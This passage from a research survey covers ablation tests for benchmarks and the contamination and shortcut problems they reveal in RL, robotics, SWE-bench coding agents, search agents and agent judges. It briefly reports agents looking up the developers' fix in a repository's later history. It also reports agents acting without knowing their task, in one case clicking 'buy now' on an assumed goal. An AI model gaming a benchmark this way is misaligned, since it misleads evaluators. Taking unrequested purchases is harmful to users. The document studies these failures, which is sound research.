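*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing past observations rather than current ones. It compared agents with and without memory in 37 cooperative scenarios, including re-creations of SMAC and SMACv2 maps. Memory gave a statistically significant advantage in only 43% of them, though the test may have missed some small advantages in the rest. Still, if current observations are enough, a benchmark doesn't test whether agents can infer hidden information from what they observe over time.

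### Agents that agree in advance

Besides determinism, conventions among agents that train together can make observations unnecessary. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) presents a game in which each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. The reward depends on the accuracy of the predictions. If each agent repeats one action every time, all of them can predict perfectly without using their observations.

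Some of the agents got no observations, not even the time step. They scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without it, compared with 9.97 for agents that had both memory and observations. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed programs, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every kind of trained agent. So the agents with observations had also been relying on the convention, which the scores of the agents without observations would not have shown on their own.

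Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two programs that repeat a cycle of actions, starting from a random point each time. The blind agents failed, and those with memory learned to work out where their partners were in the cycle. The researchers used the same algorithm as before, so the earlier agents had ignored their observations because they could play the game without them.

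### Walking to a fixed rhythm

In some tasks, acting without observations is simply a good solution. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk, hop and swim by moving each joint in a fixed rhythm:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin\big(\theta(t) + \varphi_i\big) + b_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the target position of joint $i$, and $\theta$ advances with time at one speed while the leg swings and another while it pushes. A search procedure chose the speeds and each joint's amplitude $a_i$, timing $\varphi_i$ and offset $b_i$, about a dozen numbers in total. Over five standard tasks, the resulting controller performed comparably to PPO, a common learning algorithm, but worse than SAC, a stronger one. PPO used hundreds of times as many parameters as the controller.

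On a simulated four-legged robot, SAC reached 0.81 meters per second and the fixed rhythm 0.55. Standing still scores zero, so the retained share is 0.68. On the real robot, the fixed rhythm reached 0.36 meters per second, while SAC's policy sent jerky commands and reached only 0.04. The fixed rhythm's high score without observations is therefore not evidence of a trick that works only in the simulator. But a benchmark on which a fixed rhythm does this well is a weak test of whether an agent can use its sensors to keep its balance. Random pushes lowered the fixed rhythm's score, so adding them, like sticky actions in Atari, would make the tasks a better test of this skill.

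### Robot arms that don't need the instruction

Some benchmarks for robot arms now include playback as a check. *DexArena* (2026) restores the starting state of each recorded demonstration and replays its actions, and 78% of 4,112 demonstrations succeed again. The rate is 98% for opening and closing things but 65% for inserting and assembling parts, where small deviations matter more. This measures how repeatable the simulator is, but doesn't show that one recording would solve the task from a new starting position. *RESET* (2026) reports that replayed demonstrations succeed only 8% of the time when the layout of the objects varies.

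These robots usually also get an instruction, which often adds nothing. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the LIBERO benchmark without any instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction to an existing policy, π0, with a generic command such as "do something."

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Retrained without instructions | π0 with a generic command |
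|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 43.4% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 29.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 30.2% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

In the first three suites, each scene goes with a single task, so a policy that has learned the scenes knows what to do. In the Goal suite, one scene goes with ten tasks, and 9.8% is about what a competent robot would score by choosing one of the ten at random. Lian and colleagues express the limit as

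$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \leq H(\ell \mid v)$$

Given the scene $v$, the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$ can't share more information than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. If the scene fully determines the instruction, both quantities are zero, and training on such data does not reward a policy for using the instruction.

A designer who tested only π0 would have concluded that all four suites depend heavily on the instruction. The last column comes from a different model, so the comparison is rough, but the gap probably exists because π0 had never learned what to do with a vague command. Other policies do better with poor instructions. For example, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds in 97 to 100% of episodes in the Object suite when the instruction is gibberish.

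That study also changed the instruction to name another object in view. OpenVLA-OFT did the scene's usual task in 97 to 100% of those episodes and the requested one in at most 1%, so on this suite the policy ignores the instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and policies still reached for the soup. The policies do depend on their cameras, since success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked them all out.

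## Language-model agents: removing the repository, the sources or the instructions

Language-model agents carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line or web search. Their evidence can be a code repository, web pages or the log of another agent's run. Researchers can withhold any of these, or the instruction that tells the agent what to do.

Developers use many such tasks for training as well as testing. The agent attempts a task repeatedly, an automatic check rewards the successful attempts, and training makes the behavior in those attempts more likely. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks when it reads the repository and on 45% when it relies on memory. Reading then raises the success rate by only 5 percentage points, and a small penalty for long runs could cancel out that advantage. Training on these tasks would mainly strengthen recall or guessing. It might still help somewhat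 with the intended skill, since the model that Ye and colleagues trained on geometry problems without figures also improved at problems with figures.

### Naming the faulty file without the repository

SWE-bench, the standard test of coding agents, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes each task as combining an issue (a problem report), a snapshot of the repository from the time of the report, and the developers' fix, which the agent doesn't see. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers checked.

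The agent has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Epoch AI explains that the grader then runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. An agent that changes nothing therefore fails every task. However, a wrong patch can still pass. Stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) rejected about a fifth of the leading agents' patches that the original tests had accepted.

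A model can hardly write a working patch without the repository, so Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, asked ten models only for the path of the file to fix. They gave the models just the repository's name and the issue text. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the developers had changed. The repositories in SWE-bench Verified contain 764 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never be correct, but OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

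Liang and colleagues repeated the test on other issues to see whether the models had memorized the benchmark. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy on all issues and on those whose text contains no file path or import statement.

| Source of the issues | Issues | All issues | No path in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
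| Newer issues from the same repositories | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Eleven C# repositories | 75 | 25.1% | 12.1% |

Liang and colleagues infer that models have memorized both particular benchmark issues and the repositories that SWE-bench draws on. The averages support the first inference much better than the second. If the models knew the 12 repositories unusually well, they should score higher on newer issues from those repositories than on issues from other popular projects, but the two scores are almost equal. Scores do drop sharply from older to newer issues in the same repositories. Contamination would explain that drop, but developers may also have added or moved files since the models were trained.

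Hints in the issue text are a separate problem from contamination. In 27% of the Verified issues, the text gives the path of a file that needs fixing. o3 scored 76% overall and 70% on the issues without such a path, which works out to about nine in ten on the issues with one. But these hints are about as common in the newer issues and in the other Python repositories, so they don't explain why scores are higher on SWE-bench.

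Subtler hints remain after the filtering. For example, an issue that names the class RidgeClassifierCV can lead anyone who knows scikit-learn to its folder of linear models. A model can have this general knowledge of a popular library without having seen the issue. If the newer issues are a fair comparison, the models could have achieved about two thirds of their accuracy on the filtered Verified issues without any exposure to the benchmark.

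Some issues reveal more than a file name. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports several issues in SWE-bench Verified that describe the developers' fix word for word, including the files to change. It also reports that some agents looked up the fix in the repository's later history. Removing the repository would not expose this second leak, because doing so also removes the history.

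### Remembering the code or remembering the fix

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models remember code. They deleted the functions that the developers had changed, then asked models to write them from the issue text and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's answers matched the corrected functions, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on the other Python repositories.

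However, a corrected function usually shares most of its text with the faulty one, which may have been public for years. The Claude models' answers were only a few points closer to the corrected version than to the faulty one. Most of the overlap may therefore reflect familiarity with the repository, and only a small part clearly comes from the fix.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test with two Claude models. They compared SWE-bench Verified with BeetleBox, another collection of issues, and with recent issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new tasks. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

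| Model receives | Model must name | Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | Every changed file | 65.0% | 12.2% | 17.4% | 12.0% |
| Issue only | At least one | 72.8% | 43.0% | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| Issue and file names | Every changed file | 76.0% | 21.0% | 43.1% | 28.0% |
| Issue and file names | At least one | 83.6% | 68.6% | 87.2% | 74.0% |

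Prathifkumar and colleagues stress that the models found the right files up to six times as often on Verified. That figure counts only attempts that found every changed file, which makes the comparison uneven. More than 80% of Verified tasks need changes to a single file, according to earlier work that *RepoMirage* (2026) cites, while the wide gaps between the rows suggest that the other tasks often need changes to several. When finding one correct file is enough, the advantage shrinks to about a factor of two.

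When given the file names, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the January issues than on Verified. Part of its advantage on Verified may therefore come from knowing the file names, which it could have learned from the repository without seeing the issues or fixes.

Agents that have the repository can still read little of it. *RepoMirage* counted the files that agents opened while solving tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved, and three or fewer in 88.0%. It may have remembered the code from training, or it may have searched well and needed only a small fix.

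### Disguising the repository

An agent's real task includes exploring the repository, so a better test of its reliance on memory keeps the code in place but makes it unfamiliar. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this by rewording the issue, renaming files, classes and functions, reordering definitions within files, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing its behavior. For example, the class QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. A translation layer let the agent work with the new names while the original tests still ran.

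Before doing this, they had experts reveal each issue to a model piece by piece, without the repository, and check its responses for details that the prompt had not yet mentioned. Every model they tested recalled specific details in more than 65% of the tasks, and parts of the actual patch or tests in more than 18%.

The next table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents solved.

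| Model | Original | Renamed only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

(Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others.)

The agents keep most of their original scores, which is good evidence that they can solve many of these tasks without familiar names. The drop is harder to interpret because names also carry meaning. A class for database queries is easier to understand if its name contains "query" than if it contains "ledger." To check whether the changes make the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. Its solve rate was 17.3% both with and without the changes.

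That is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the changes reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. The same proportion here would be four or five tasks, a drop small enough that chance could hide it. The number of actions is more informative. The changes made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on the old tasks but only 8% more on the new ones, which suggests it already knew where to look in the old repositories.

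### Removing tasks whose fixes were public

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) doesn't test for contamination by comparing the model's patch with the real fix, because a model can infer the fix from the issue, or remember it and write it differently, so the comparison can't reliably separate recall from reasoning. Instead, it checks whether the model was trained on the repository, by asking it to complete distinctive fragments of the code, and whether the fix was still in the repository at the end of the model's training data. If both are true, it treats the task as contaminated and removes it.

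All the closed models appeared to have trained on all the repositories, so the second check determined which tasks remained. For the top entry on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, 174 of the 500 tasks remained, and its score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. The top ten entries lost between 5% and 12% of their original scores. The losses exceeded 20% on bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, but only 21 to 25 of those tasks remained.

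The overall loss shrank from 42.5% for a model released in 2023 to 5.2% for one released in 2025. Wu and colleagues interpret this as better generalization in newer models. The drop fits that interpretation, but when a model solves most tasks, its scores on the two groups also have less room to differ. The remaining tasks may also be unusual, since many remain because developers later removed or rewrote the fix.

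A repository task can contain other evidence that an agent may not need. In *SWE-PolyVision*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from 92 software issues that each had at least two, but kept the repository and text. The pictures changed which tasks the eleven models solved, but did not raise every model's success rate. An agent that can run the code may be able to reproduce a problem without a screenshot.

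### Questions that should require a search

Research agents have to find their evidence on the web, so the ablation removes their search tool. A model may still be able to answer the questions from what it learned in pretraining.

In *Mr.LHDR*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent shortcuts by writing 102 questions with long chains of evidence, which average 12.1 intermediate conclusions. One question requires the agent to recognize an iPhone in a photo, connect its titanium frame to a spy plane, and trace that plane to a museum and then to the Smithsonian Institution. The answer is a word on someone's shirt in a government video.

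Reviewers gave each finished question to a model with web access. If a single reply contained the answer or revealed a direct way to search for it, they rewrote or rejected the question. This should also catch questions the model can answer from memory. But one failed reply is weak evidence that the model can't answer the question, and another model may have memorized the answer.

In the final results, GPT-5.5 with search answered 43.1% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 34.3% without a search tool, the same as o3 with search and slightly more than the specialized system o3 Deep Research, which answered 32.4%. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain many of Gemini's 35 correct answers, because the answers are mostly names, numbers or short phrases. About a third of the benchmark is therefore still answerable from the question, the image and a strong model's memory.

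These are different models, so the scores don't show what share of its score a model keeps without search. Measuring that would require running Gemini with search too. Test makers could also filter questions more strictly by asking several strong models each one repeatedly without search, much as MMMU-Pro did without images.

Guo and colleagues also score the chain of reasoning. Their checklist score is the average share of necessary conclusions that a response states correctly. A stricter version gives credit for a conclusion only if the response also states everything it depends on. If $a_j$ is 1 when conclusion $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $D_j$ contains its direct prerequisites, the credit is

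$$s_j = a_j \prod_{k \in D_j} s_k$$

If a response misses only the second of four conclusions that build on each other, its checklist score is 3/4, but its stricter score is 1/4 because the last two conclusions depend on the one it missed.

A model can do well even on the stricter score without searching. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 70.1% without the tool, while GPT-5.5 reached 70.3% with it. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the score depends on what a response states and doesn't show whether the agent retrieved any of it.

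They did run a proper ablation on the images, with the model Qwen3-VL-235B:

| | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist score | 39.3% | 26.9% |
| Stricter checklist score | 34.2% | 21.6% |
| Correct final answers | 7.8% | 3.9% |

Both checklist scores dropped by well over the margin of error. The number of correct final answers fell from eight to four, which could be due to chance. More surprisingly, the model kept about two thirds of its checklist score without the image, although every question was supposed to need evidence other than text. A model may need the image for one step but still be able to work out others from the question's text. The final answer is therefore a better test of whether the whole chain of steps needs the image, but this model answered too few questions correctly to give a clear result.

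### Acting without a task

An agent also needs to know what its user wants. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left everything else in place, including the agent's earlier actions and its current observation. The prompt allowed the model to act or ask the user a question.

The study used three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online store). It took 400 situations from recorded runs and collected ten responses to each from five models. The table shows how often the models took an action without asking about the task.

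| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

The models acted more often when the situation suggested a next step. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time in such situations, for example when it had just picked up an object and arrived at a closed safe. It acted 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or destination.

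Many models wrote that they didn't know the task but acted anyway. DeepSeek wrote this with 920 of its 960 actions in WebShop. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the goal, assumed the user wanted gray curtains because an earlier step had selected gray, and clicked "buy now."

These percentages measure willingness to act, not success. Each response is a single step partway through a run that began with a real task, so the earlier actions may reveal the goal, and the next step may well be right. Other steps, such as looking around, are useful for almost any goal. Measuring success without the task would require letting the agents finish whole episodes and comparing the results with chance and with their usual success rate.

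If agents often succeed without the task description, they can infer the task from the environment, as in the robot-arm scenes that each had only one instruction. The designer should then offer several goals for the same scene. If agents act without the description but fail, the environment may be sound, and developers need to train the agents to ask for it, because even one unjustified action in a store can be costly.

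### Training agents to use the task

Liu and colleagues suspect that training contributes to this behavior. A model learning to imitate recorded runs can often predict the next action from the previous ones, with little use of the task description.

To test this, they trained models on recorded runs with complete descriptions, then replaced the instruction with a new task for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models chose the recorded action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that it had to put two cellphones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Training also reduced the models' attention to the words of the task description, but the wrong actions are stronger evidence because a model can carry information about the task through other words.

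Their remedy adds a term to the training loss. For each recorded response, they calculate its average negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model considers the response improbable. They do this once with the real task ($L_{\text{src}}$) and once with a similar but different task ($L_{\text{rep}}$). The ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\text{src}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high ratio means that the response fits the real task better than the replacement. If $r$ is the current ratio divided by the ratio before training, the penalty for one response is

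$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} -\log r & \text{if } r < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The full training loss is the ordinary loss for imitating the recorded responses plus 0.3 times the average penalty. Suppose that before training, a response has a loss of 1.0 with the real task and 1.5 with the replacement, and that these later fall to 0.20 and 0.22. The model predicts the response better, but the task now makes little difference. The ratio of the second loss to the first has fallen from 1.5 to 1.1, so the penalty is $-\log(1.1/1.5) \approx 0.31$. If the ratio stays at 1.5 or rises, there is no penalty.

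On new types of tasks, this raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 54.9% to 59.4% in ALFWorld, from 25.4% to 32.3% in ScienceWorld and from 47.3% to 51.0% in WebShop. Only the ScienceWorld gain clearly exceeds the variation between training runs, but the average also rose for two other models. Choosing the replacement tasks at random brought almost no improvement, perhaps because the recorded response was already so implausible for them that the model had little to learn.

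Most of this evidence concerns imitation. Liu and colleagues found similar changes after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but they tried it with only one model, which had 4 billion parameters. The coding and search studies tested models that had already been trained, so they don't show what agents would learn from rewards on those tasks.

### Judges that see one step at a time

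A model that judges an agent's work also needs evidence, usually the log of the whole run. To find the step that caused a failure, it should compare steps with each other. In one household run, the agent says that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that the book isn't there.

Xu and Gao tested whether a judge needs this comparison. They trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing the others. On runs from one agent system in the benchmark Who&When Pro, it identified the faulty step in all 311 cases, while GPT-4.1, given the whole logs, did so in 58.8%. On 3,276 runs from another system, the classifier identified the faulty step 95.2% of the time using only the agent's written reasoning.

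The benchmark's errors came from an extra instruction inserted at one step, which seems to have left traces in the wording. Removing obvious repeated phrases lowered the classifier's accuracy on the first system only to 98.4%. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7% on that system, but the test with added reasoning showed that they depended heavily on where the reasoning stopped. If developers used such a model to give rewards, it could penalize the wrong steps in any run without that cue.

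A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes 108 inserted errors with 55 failures that agents made on their own. A classifier that sees only the current step tied with GPT-4.1, each finding 82 of the 163 errors. But the classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, compared with 48.1% and 54.5% for GPT-4.1. The tie therefore depends on the mixture. (Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, since all the coding failures were inserted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of tasks.)

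GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, or 57%. Xu and Gao call this percentage residual accuracy. It corresponds to a model's score on the hard subset of SNLI.

### Doing nothing and blaming everyone

A simple strategy can also score well because of the scoring rule. In Aegis, a third benchmark, the judge must name which agents in a group made mistakes. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they required exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

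For agents that carry out tasks, a comparable baseline is an agent that does nothing. If a grader only checks whether a database ends up in the correct state, this agent passes every task in which nothing should change. SWE-bench avoids this because each task includes tests that fail until the agent fixes the bug.

Developers can apply the same idea to other parts of a training environment. A reward model, which scores an agent's answers during training, should be much worse at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones when the question is missing. If it isn't, it may be rewarding style. Developers can also remove the second half of a mathematics problem. A model that still gives the right answer has probably seen the problem before, unless the first half was enough to solve it or the answer was easy to guess.
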